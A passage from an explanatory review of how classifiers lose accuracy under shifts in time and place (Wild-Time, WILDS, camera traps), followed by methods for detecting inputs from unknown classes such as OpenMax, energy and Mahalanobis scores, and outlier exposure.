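The other task was to assign seven subject labels to abstracts submitted to the preprint server arXiv between 2000 and 2025. The score is macro AUC, the probability that a paper with a given label ranks above one without it, averaged over the labels. Most models lose about 3 points, from roughly 98% to 95%, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs more than doubles, from about 2% to 5%. Two frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lose 6.5 and 7.3 points.

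Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small loss to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that had already learned much of the later vocabulary. All the trained text models use its frozen word representations. This also limits what we can infer from the test about future accuracy, because a classifier trained on labels only up to 2000 has still had indirect access, through RoBERTa, to almost two more decades of language.

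### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an older benchmark, also includes the portraits and abstracts. It covers six tasks in which the data change naturally over time, and its main test splits each task's data at a single cutoff. Scores are accuracies, except for predicting deaths in hospital, which is scored by AUC.

| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
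| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News category, from headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject category, from preprint titles | 53.8% | 45.9% |

*Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20% in its abstract, but the gaps in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier score. Both figures overstate the typical system's loss, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially.

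Accuracy on *Wild-Time*'s preprint task falls by 7.8 points, more than twice the drop for most models in Holzinger and Colletti's version. *Wild-Time* supplies only the title, has 172 categories instead of seven, and counts each prediction as right or wrong instead of scoring a ranking. The apparent loss from drift therefore depends on the difficulty of the task and on the measure, even with papers from the same server.

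Losses in real use can be larger. Yao and colleagues describe a model that predicted flu incidence from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008, but by 2013 it predicted twice the true incidence.

### Language models and the knowledge cutoff

A large language model learns from text collected up to some date, its knowledge cutoff. Text written later can differ in vocabulary and topics, and the facts it reports may have changed. Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Lazaridou and others that language models are worse at predicting text written after their training period, and that the later the text was written, the worse they do.

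A system can have more than one training cutoff. The headline classifier in *Wild-Time* starts from DistilBERT, a general language model published in 2019, and then learns news categories from headlines up to 2015. DistilBERT's general training data may well have included text from 2016 and 2017. The classifier's accuracy still falls from 79.4% to 70.4% on headlines after 2015, so a later cutoff for the underlying model did not keep what the classifier had learned about news categories up to date.

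Models fail in a different way on questions about facts. As with Messi's transfer, the model can interpret the question correctly but give an outdated answer, and rephrasing the question or asking for more careful reasoning cannot supply the missing fact. A model also cannot answer from memory a question about an event that happened after the cutoff, though in this case a cautious model has at least some chance of detecting that it has no information about the event.

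Retrieval supplies the missing information at the time of use by finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input. Yang and colleagues class this as a form of domain adaptation, along with fine-tuning on new knowledge and editing the model directly. Retrieval changes x, in the terms of the previous section. Once the input includes a current team list, the answer to the question about Messi follows from the list. This relation is much more stable than the one between the question alone and its answer.

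Retrieval can recover the lost accuracy for a fact that someone has written down, if the search finds a current page and the model uses it instead of what it learned in training. Old pages remain online, so a search about a transferred player can also return pages that name the former club. Retrieval helps less when the drift is in a pattern that no single document states, such as what kind of headline an editor files under a given heading.

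### New cameras, hospitals and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference for changes of place. It contains ten datasets, three of which show how different the shifts can be.

In the wildlife camera benchmark, a model must identify which of 182 species a picture shows. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), a study of the benchmark, lists about 130,000 training pictures from 243 cameras and a test set from 48 other cameras. Light, camera angle, vegetation and the frequency of each animal differ between cameras. For each species, the F1 score combines the share of its pictures that the model identifies correctly with the share of the model's labels for that species that are right. The benchmark uses macro F1, which averages these scores across species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

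The model is trained to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients, then tested on patches from a hospital outside the training set. Earlier work suggested that the main source of variation was differences in how laboratories stain tissue.

In one test, models classify satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions. The test therefore combines time and place.

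| Dataset | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Hospitals (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Satellite images (worst-region accuracy) | 48.6% | 32.3% |

A low score in a new place may only mean that the place is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where plants that grow close together are hard for any model to count. To rule this out for the satellite images, they trained a second model on a mixture that included some images from the test period, and tested both models on that period. The 16-point gap is therefore due to what the first model had not seen. For the cameras, they argue that randomly splitting so many sites makes the two groups about equally hard. The in-domain score for the hospitals comes from the training hospitals, so the 23-point gap may include a difference in difficulty. The gap also varies between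 otherwise identical training runs, across which out-of-domain accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

Koh and colleagues also selected shifts that caused large drops in performance. They list several realistic shifts that they left out because performance barely changed, including object recognition from cars in different locations and sentiment in Amazon reviews across product categories and years. Holzinger and Colletti later did find a loss over time on Amazon reviews, using a measure that gives the rare low ratings as much weight as the common high ones.

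Scores on the new cameras and the new hospital have risen a great deal since 2020. On Wizwand, a leaderboard site that collects published results, the highest entry in *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* has a macro F1 of 46.0 on the unseen cameras. The entry dates from 2022 and uses a large vision Transformer. Its score almost equals the original baseline's in-domain score, but a larger network would also do better on familiar cameras, so the gap between old and new cameras may remain.

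For the hospitals, Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists a 2024 result of 95.4% accuracy, above the 93.2% that the original model reached on its own hospitals. Plain training reaches 92.1% with targeted augmentation, which adds copies of the training images altered to suit this dataset. People knew about stain variation in advance and can imitate it, which fits Zhou's point that simulating changes beforehand works for people who know what will change. A new camera site changes the vegetation, angles and mix of animals all at once, which is harder to imitate.

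### One camera over time

Ecologists often care more about the cameras they already have than about new ones. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras from 17 datasets, each with at least six months of pictures. They divided each camera's pictures into intervals of about 30 days and tested models on the intervals in order.

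Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on biological data that can choose among species names without training at the site. Its accuracy is above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. An average over all cameras would hide this spread, and the researchers consider it an open problem to predict which group a new camera will fall into.

Fine-tuning the model on all labelled pictures so far lowered its average accuracy on the next interval from 75.8% to 53.2% across 20 cameras. Accuracy fell at every camera, and at one it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Fine-tuning fewer of the model's parameters and correcting for rare species during training brought the average to 82.2%, but the original model was still more accurate at five of the 20 cameras.

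Drift explains only part of the fall to 53.2%. A camera records only the animals that pass it, so one month may provide hundreds of pictures of one species and hardly any of another. Fine-tuning on such data biases the model towards the common species, and because the tests weight all species equally, this bias lowers the score. Jeon and colleagues name the imbalance and the change between intervals as the two main causes. Their setting is also easier than many real ones. The model receives a list of the species expected at the site, and a detector first crops each image to the animal and a margin of background. The model never has to deal with a species missing from the list.

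### Special training methods and plain training

Plain training minimises the average error on the training examples and ignores where or when each one came from. Many researchers have tried to do better by using that information. Tamang and colleagues group these methods by the target data available. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs, while domain generalisation has no target data.

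Koh and colleagues tested three methods that need only data from the training domains. CORAL penalises a network when the means and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. IRM penalises features when the best final classifier for them differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever domain currently has the highest loss.

| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
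|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Hospitals | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Satellite images, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

On the first three datasets, the only improvement over plain training is CORAL's 1.8 points on the cameras, and several results are far worse. Koh and colleagues note that this agrees with what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 on the standard tests for domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also introduced DomainBed, a test suite that compares such methods with plain training after tuning both equally carefully.

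The exception is toxic comment detection, where comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention and the score is for the worst-served group. Every group occurs in training, though some are rare, and the successful methods give the rare groups more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to the extra sampling of these groups in their implementation, not to the penalties themselves. Importance weighting can also work here because the rare groups have training examples to reweight, unlike a camera site absent from training.

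The theory in the previous section suggests one reason why feature matching may fail. Making the domains look alike reduces the divergence in Ben-David's bound, but can also remove information that distinguishes the classes, which raises the joint error λ.

Later comparisons came to similar conclusions. Yao and colleagues tested 13 approaches on changes over time and found none that was consistently more robust than plain training. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training raised accuracy on later portraits from 79.5% to 84.3%, but lowered it on hospital readmissions from 61.3% to 59.1%. A method that protects old knowledge during gradual updates gained 5 points on predicting readmissions but lost 11 on predicting deaths from the same hospital records. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports that methods designed to use unlabelled target data also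 had limited success on the WILDS datasets.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings improved the plain baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images. A new method may therefore beat a poorly tuned baseline without contributing anything itself. On the wildlife cameras, a larger network helped more than any of the three penalties. Wizwand lists a macro F1 of 41.4 for a large vision Transformer with plain training, 10 points above the original baseline.

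### Accuracy on the line

If models that are more accurate on the old data are also more accurate on the new data, developers can choose a model without labels for the new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because, when each model's accuracy on the new data is plotted against its accuracy on the old data, the points fall close to a straight line.

The portraits follow it closely. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that accuracy in the training period does not predict robustness over time, and they advise against selecting a model by that accuracy alone. But their results for the 21 image models lie almost exactly on a line, with a correlation above 0.99:

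accuracy on later years ≈ 7.6 + 0.77 × accuracy in the model's own period (both in %).

The slope is below one, so the better models lose more points, as the researchers observe, but they remain the better models. The largest convolutional network has one of the largest decays of the 21 and also the highest accuracy on later years. Someone choosing one of these networks to leave in use should therefore go by the score at training time. The size of the decay helps in deciding how far to trust that score once the model is in use.

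To separate robustness from accuracy, a model's effective robustness is defined as its target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs from the web, averages 73.2% on portraits from its own period. The line predicts 63.8% for later years, and CLIP scores 64.1%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. SigLIP, another image-text model, has an effective robustness of −0.2 points. ConvNeXt-S, which was trained on labelled photographs, has the highest value, 1.7 points. The frozen encoders' small decay is therefore about what would be expected of any model with their modest accuracy. Web-scale pretraining did not make them unusually robust in this test, although the test restricted them to a frozen encoder with a linear layer on top and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

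The pattern has exceptions. With the Amazon reviews from early 2014, the recurrent network was ahead in its own period but behind afterwards. For the wildlife cameras, *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between scores on the 32 validation cameras and the 48 test cameras, although the training data included neither group. Even when developers have labelled pictures from new sites, the model that does best on them may not do best at the next sites.

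Effective robustness is harder to interpret for a model that works without task-specific training, such as BioCLIP 2 at a new camera. Such a model has no source test set of the usual kind, so there is no obvious source accuracy to compare with its accuracy at the new site. Its training data may also include pictures much like those from that site. If so, a high score shows that the data covered the site's conditions, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would do at a site the data did not cover.

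## How can a classifier tell that an input belongs to no class it knows?

The model that Jeon and colleagues tested always had the right species on its list, but a classifier trained only on deer and foxes may also be given a photo of a badger. To answer "unknown", a system needs a score that tends to differ between known and unseen classes, and a threshold for rejecting inputs. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score and whether they require changes to training.

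### Why every input receives a known label

The early layers of a neural classifier turn a picture into features, a list of numbers that summarise what the picture shows. A final layer uses the features to compute one score per known class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class i) = e^(logit i) / Σ e^(logit j), summed over the known classes j.

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, so it assigns every point in feature space to a known class, even in regions that contain no training pictures. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues explain that dividing the whole space this way helps a classifier generalise under the closed-set assumption. For example, an odd-looking deer far from all the training deer still gets the right label if it falls on the deer side of the boundary.

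A classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. With a linear final layer, the gap between two logits grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between their classes. Suppose the "fox" logit exceeds the "deer" logit by 2 at some point, which gives a fox probability of 88%. Five times as far from the boundary, the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, even if the nearest training example of a fox is far away.

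A classifier can score each class separately, so that one class's score doesn't depend on the others. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) does this with outputs that each lie between 0 and 1, so all of them can be low at once. But a linear output with a threshold still assigns half of the feature space to its class. The method therefore needs a separate rule for where a class should not apply, which it bases on how low the outputs for that class go on the class's training examples.

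### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space. Far from the data there is no good reason to prefer one label to another, so they treat all labels there, known and unknown, as equally likely. They then measure how much a classifier claims without evidence:

open space risk = volume of open space that the classifier accepts as the class / total volume that it accepts as the class.

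They measure both volumes inside a large ball that contains the training examples, because no uniform distribution can cover an infinite space. They also do not define "far". *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version in which open space is everything outside balls of radius r around the training examples.

Suppose the camera's software uses a single feature, the animal's height at the shoulder. The training foxes are 35 to 45 cm tall and the training deer are 70 to 110 cm, with no large gaps in either range. A support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, would put the boundary at 57.5 cm and label everything taller a deer.

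If r is 10 cm, heights from 60 to 120 cm count as close to a training deer. If the measured space ends at 300 cm, the classifier accepts 242.5 cm of heights as deer, of which 182.5 cm are open space, so the risk is 75%. Extending the space to 600 cm raises the risk to 89%. If the software also rejects everything above 125 cm, it accepts only 67.5 cm, of which 7.5 cm are open space, so the risk is 11% however large the measured space is.

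Scheirer and colleagues based their 1-vs-Set machine on this second limit. It adds a second plane parallel to the support vector machine's boundary, accepts inputs between the two, and adjusts both planes. The accepted region is bounded when there is one feature, but with two, such as height and body length, it becomes an endless strip that contains animals of normal height and any length. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the accepted region is still infinite, so some open space risk remains.

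A classifier could avoid open space risk by accepting almost nothing, so the open-set objective weighs it against errors on the training data. The aim is to find the classifier f that minimises

open space risk(f) + λ · training error(f),

where developers choose the constant λ. It multiplies the training error, so a larger λ makes the classifier more willing to claim open space.

Suppose that one training deer in 500 was 150 cm tall and the rest were as before. An upper limit of 110 cm misclassifies that deer, for a training error of 0.2%, and has an open space risk of 4.8%. A limit of 150 cm makes no training errors, but it includes the empty range from 120 to 140 cm and has a risk of 24%. The lower limit scores better on the objective unless λ is above about 98. If the tall deer were not in the data, a limit of 110 cm would score better than one of 125 cm at any λ, because both classify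 every training deer correctly and the lower limit has less open space risk. The software would then reject a deer of 112 cm. Neither term in the objective measures this mistake, so developers need held-out deer to detect it.

Later methods made a class's probability fall as an input moves away from the class's training data in any direction. Researchers call such a model a compact abating probability model. Accepting only inputs whose probability exceeds a threshold then limits the classifier to a bounded region around the known examples. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* argues that only a few shallow models behave this way, and therefore redefines open space for deep networks. Another way to bound each class is to fit a separate one-class model to it, such as the smallest sphere that encloses its examples, but Geng and colleagues report that this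 approach detects new classes rather poorly.

Limiting open space risk helps only with unknowns in open space. A badger 30 cm tall is within 10 cm of the height of a training fox, so a classifier with no open space risk could still call it a fox. Measuring the risk by volume also treats all open space alike, even though a camera in a nature reserve is much more likely to photograph a 58 cm wolf cub than a 300 cm elephant.

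Scheirer and colleagues include openness in their formal definition of the task, which requires it to be above zero. For the common test that treats six of the ten MNIST digits as known, there are 6 training classes, 6 target classes and 10 test classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × 6 / (10 + 6)) = 1 − √(12/16) ≈ 0.13.

Geng and colleagues' corrected formula gives the same figure because the training classes are also the target classes. A test with 1,000 known classes and 360 unseen ones has an openness of only 0.08, despite having 90 times as many unseen classes.

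### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult brought these ideas to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). They argue that a classifier should measure distance from the training data in the network's internal representation rather than in pixels. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged.

OpenMax uses the whole list of logits for an image, which Bendale and Boult call its activation vector, because the pattern across classes can help show whether the image belongs to a known class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs. An artificial image designed to get a high "hammerhead" logit usually lacks this pattern, as do many images of unseen classes.

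**Before use**, the developers take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average the activation vectors of each class, which gives one mean vector per class. They then measure how far each of those images lies from its class mean and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class. To these they fit a Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. For an input at distance d from the mean, the curve gives

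outlier probability = 1 − exp(−((d − a)/b)^c),

where a, b and c come from the fit. This probability is near zero at distances that are ordinary for the class and approaches one beyond its most distant training images. Each class gets its own curve because some classes vary much more than others.

When classifying an input, OpenMax computes the outlier probability for the few classes with the highest activations. It multiplies each of those activations by a weight, which is lower the further the input lies from the class mean. The correction is strongest for the top class and weaker for each class after it. If OpenMax corrects ten classes, the top one can lose up to 90% of its activation and the next up to 80%. (This description follows the paper's text. The printed weight formula has the opposite effect, reducing activations most for inputs near the mean.) OpenMax adds all the activation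 it removes to an extra "unknown" score, then applies a softmax over the known classes and "unknown" to get the final probabilities.

Suppose that the camera knows foxes, deer and hares, and that a picture of a badger has activations 6, 2 and 1. Under softmax,

p(fox) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 403.4 / 413.5 ≈ 0.98.

The picture is far enough from the fox mean to get a weight of 0.5, and for simplicity the other activations stay the same. The fox activation falls to 3, and the removed 3 goes to "unknown":

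p(fox) = p(unknown) = e³ / (e³ + e² + e¹ + e³) = 20.1 / 50.3 ≈ 0.40.

The fox and unknown scores tie. If the picture were further from the fox class mean and the weight were 0.4, the fox activation would be 2.4 and the unknown score 3.6, giving probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.63. OpenMax would then return "unknown".

It also rejects an input when the highest class probability is below a threshold, so it might reject the badger even with the tie. Bendale and Boult kept this threshold because an unseen class that resembles a known one may produce an activation vector fairly close to the known class's mean. For example, another species of shark would activate many of the same classes as a hammerhead, but more weakly.

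Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the unknown probability limits open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. The proof doesn't cover how the network turns images into activations. If the network gives a badger the same activations as a fox, OpenMax accepts the badger. Bendale and Boult also suggest setting the method's parameters with training images plus a sample of images from other classes, so it uses some information about unknowns. In their test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of 80,000 test images than softmax with a threshold.

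### Softmax, logit and energy scores

Many detectors are simpler than OpenMax. They compute one score for each input from a trained network and accept the input as known if the score is high enough. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out known inputs. This requires no examples of unknown inputs, so developers can't tell from it how many unknown inputs the detector will wrongly accept.

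The oldest of these scores for deep networks is the **maximum softmax probability**, the probability the network assigns to the class it chooses. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They showed that this probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. A digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%, because the exponential in softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. Their method can still work because it uses only the order of the scores, and correctly classified inputs tended to score even higher than the noise.

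A detector that uses the maximum softmax probability relies on the assumption that unknown inputs are ambiguous to the network, with the probability spread over several classes. *Learning and the Unknown* rejects this assumption when it distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones. ODIN, a 2018 method, tries to widen the gap between known and unknown inputs by making small changes to the input and dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies found that the temperature was the key to ODIN's success because it brought the score closer to the original logits.

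The **maximum logit** uses those logits directly. It is the highest class score before softmax. The **energy score**, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ e^(logit j).

Low energy indicates a known input, so detectors usually report the negative energy, −E(x), which, like the other scores, is high for known inputs. It is never below the maximum logit and is close to it when one class's logit is much larger than the rest. The table gives all three scores for three invented inputs.

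| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67 | 12 | 12.41 |
| 12, 12, 0 | 0.50 | 12 | 12.69 |

The first two inputs have the same softmax probabilities because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e¹⁰, which cancels in the division. Energy, unlike softmax, depends on the overall level of the logits. The third input could be a blurred animal that matches "fox" and "deer" equally well. A detector using maximum softmax probability would reject it first, since its value is the lowest of the three, even though it is the most familiar input by energy.

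The scores are related by a simple identity:

log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit + E(x).

Known inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy. The log of the highest softmax probability is the sum of these two values, so the differences partly cancel. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why softmax separates known from unknown inputs less well than energy does. In one of their examples, a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

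"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution, because training lowers the energy of training examples. A training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others, which lowers the energy of an example that the network already classifies correctly. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for logits of 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10. It never directly rewards the high overall logits that give known inputs low energy. The energy score therefore relies on a tendency of trained networks that the loss does not enforce. It also assumes that inputs from unseen classes produce low logits for every known class, but a badger with enough fox-like features can have a high fox logit and therefore low energy.

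Estimating the density p(x) directly can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used a model that learned the density of CIFAR-10 images, and it gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on.

### Distance and neighbour scores

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. They can use information that the final layer discards. That layer reduces hundreds or thousands of numbers to one per class, so two pictures may have the same logits but very different features.

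**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input is from a class mean relative to how much the features normally vary. The detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with a separate mean μ for each but one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. For an input with features z, the squared distance to a class is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the score is based on the smallest distance to any class. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A picture 5 units from the fox mean along the first feature is only half a standard deviation away and looks ordinary. The same 5 units along the second feature is five standard deviations, which is very unusual for a fox. Ordinary straight-line distance would treat the two pictures alike.

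Pictures can also be unusual in ways that have little to do with their class. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. According to *SABRE* (2026), this correction improves detection of unknowns that resemble the known classes. Mahalanobis++, a recent modification, scales every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians, so that differences in length do not distort them.

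A **nearest-neighbour score** is the distance from the input to its nearest training example. Using the k-th nearest instead makes the score less sensitive to a single odd example. Neither version assumes that a class has a particular shape. Suppose that along one feature the summer foxes cluster around −5 and the winter foxes around +5. Their mean is 0, so a badger at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the foxes, even though no fox is near it. Its nearest-neighbour score is about 5. The detector has to store the training features and search them for every new input, which takes memory and time.

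All these distances work only if the network maps unseen classes to different places from known ones. A network trained only to tell deer from foxes does not need to record facial stripes. If its features describe only size and colour, it may place a badger among the foxes, and no distance computed from those features can separate them. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that networks with better accuracy on the known classes also tend to do better at open-set recognition, and concludes that strong pretrained networks are especially relevant to it. Pretraining on many other kinds of object makes a network more likely to record features such as stripes.

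### Training on examples of something else

Developers can also change the training so that the network responds differently to unknowns. **Outlier exposure**, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, adds a collection of inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The network still learns to classify the known examples, but it also learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier. With k known classes, the loss is

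average over known examples of −log p(correct class)
+ λ × average over outliers of −(1/k) Σ log p(class c).

The second term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output. For a camera with two classes, an output of 50% fox and 50% deer on an outlier gives the lowest possible value, 0.69, while 98% fox and 2% deer gives 1.97. With λ at 0.5, the value used in the image experiments, the confident answer adds 0.64 more to the loss than the even one. After training, the score is still the network's maximum softmax probability.

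The outliers need not resemble the unknown inputs the system later receives. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with everyday photographs as outliers, and it also became better at detecting emojis as unknown. The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 to 30 classes of outliers clearly improved detection, but going beyond 50 hardly helped. Using 50,000 outlier images worked almost as well as using the full collection of 80 million.

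Outlier exposure can also fail if the outliers are poorly chosen. If they differ from the known data in some trivial way, the network can learn only that difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of unknown. In their text experiments, detection improved considerably when they processed the outliers to look more like the known data. The method thus assumes that whatever separates the known classes from the collected outliers also separates those classes from future unknowns. For the camera, a collection of furniture and street scenes might teach the network to recognise indoor and street pictures, which would not help with a badger.

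Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. Their training adds a penalty when a known example's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below a second, higher limit. The penalty is the square of the difference between the energy and the limit. With limits of −20 and −5, a known example at −15 adds 25 and an outlier at −8 adds 9. The loss now depends on the overall level of the logits, which corrects the weakness of the plain energy score, but only for known data and the outliers in the collection.

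**An extra "other" class** is a background class trained on the collected outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that even with outlier exposure, such a reject class was less competitive than scores from a classifier with only the known classes. One possible reason is that "other" must behave like a category. Its training examples occupy part of the feature space, and the final layer extends that part outwards, as it does for deer and foxes. A badger is classified as "other" only if it falls in that extended region. Outlier exposure only trains the network to avoid preferring any known class for outliers, so the network doesn't have to find a common appearance for everything unknown.

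**Generated unknowns** can stand in for a collection of real outliers. A 2018 method by Lee and colleagues uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images by competing with a second that judges them. It generates examples near the boundaries of the known classes, while the classifier is trained to have low confidence on them. The method assumes that the important unknowns lie just outside the known classes, and that a generator trained on those classes can produce them. A generator trained only on deer and foxes might produce something between the two, but it has no examples from which to learn a badger's stripes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the method's published code without tuning it to each test, it helped only a little, and further training with real outliers improved detection much more.

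**Reciprocal points** don't require real or generated outliers. Ordinary prototype methods learn a point that represents each class and assign an input to the nearest one. Reciprocal point learning, whose adversarial version is called ARPL, instead learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class. The further an input's features are from the reciprocal point for foxes, the more strongly the method classifies the input as a fox. A limit on these distances keeps the known classes within a bounded region, which serves the same purpose as reducing open space risk.

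Suppose that the reciprocal points for "fox" and "deer" lie on a line at −1 and +1, and that the system chooses the class whose point is farther from the input. A fox at +5 is 6 units from the fox point and 4 from the deer point, so the system chooses "fox". For a deer at −5, the distances are reversed. An input at 0 is only 1 unit from each point, which is weak evidence for either class, so the system rejects it. The method assumes that unseen classes end up in this middle region because the network has not learned to push them outwards. A badger that shares the features that push foxes outwards will end up near the foxes, and the system will label it "fox".

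### The best-supported methods of 2025 and 2026

Most of these ideas date from 2013 to 2022, and current detectors largely refine or combine them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 scores for already trained networks on eight image classifiers. Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant came first on six of the eight, though its lead over the next-best score was small. The comparison is relatively impartial because the paper introduced a set of test images rather than a new detector.

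Researchers promoting other methods have also found the Mahalanobis family hard to beat. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes scoring an input by how much it adds to the diversity of the known features. Averaged over several networks on OpenOOD, a standard set of tests, the new score came first and relative Mahalanobis++ second. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, its own method wrongly accepted 41.0% of unknowns on a vision Transformer, against 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis and 44.4% for the original Mahalanobis method. Each paper ranks its own method first, so the strong second place of a Mahalanobis method is arguably the more reliable result.

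The ranking of detection scores depends on the network. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) averaged results over four convolutional networks. Among the established scores, the maximum logit had the highest AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random known input above a random unknown one. ViM, which combines features with logits, accepted the smallest share of unknowns. *Vendi Novelty Scores* reports that SCALE, which adjusts the features before computing energy, outperformed the paper's own method on a residual network but not consistently on others.

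In *Open Horizons* (2025), changing the network made far more difference than changing the score. On the features of one frozen residual network, energy had an AUROC of 0.65 and Mahalanobis distance 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. On CLIP's features, all four scores tested had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.88, with nearest neighbours slightly ahead. For a pretrained Transformer, a Mahalanobis score on normalised features is a well-supported first choice, and for a convolutional network, the maximum logit or energy is a sensible alternative that takes almost no computation.

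Several recent methods combine scores because each score misses different unknown inputs. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) truncates extreme features and then merges the scores. *TriScore* (2026) combines energy with probes of the classifier's boundaries and a check on whether its output stays consistent when the image is transformed. Combining scores cannot recover information that the network never recorded, so it helps most when at least one score reflects that the input is unknown.

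Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, address inputs like the badger, which are so close to a known class that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. A single threshold applies the same standard to every class. Their method, EGUR-A, tests whether the predicted class has enough evidence to accept this particular input by comparing it with nearby examples of that class, and adds a measure of what the known classes as a whole leave unexplained. It sets the balance between the two using only known examples, which avoids tuning the detector on sample unknowns that may differ from the ones it later encounters. The method can still detect a badger only if it differs from the foxes in some feature that the network has kept.

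## How well do unknown-class detectors work, and what do they measure?

The detectors described so far give each input a score, and researchers judge them mainly by AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It does not depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one in use. FPR@95 is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs.

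### What the two numbers hide

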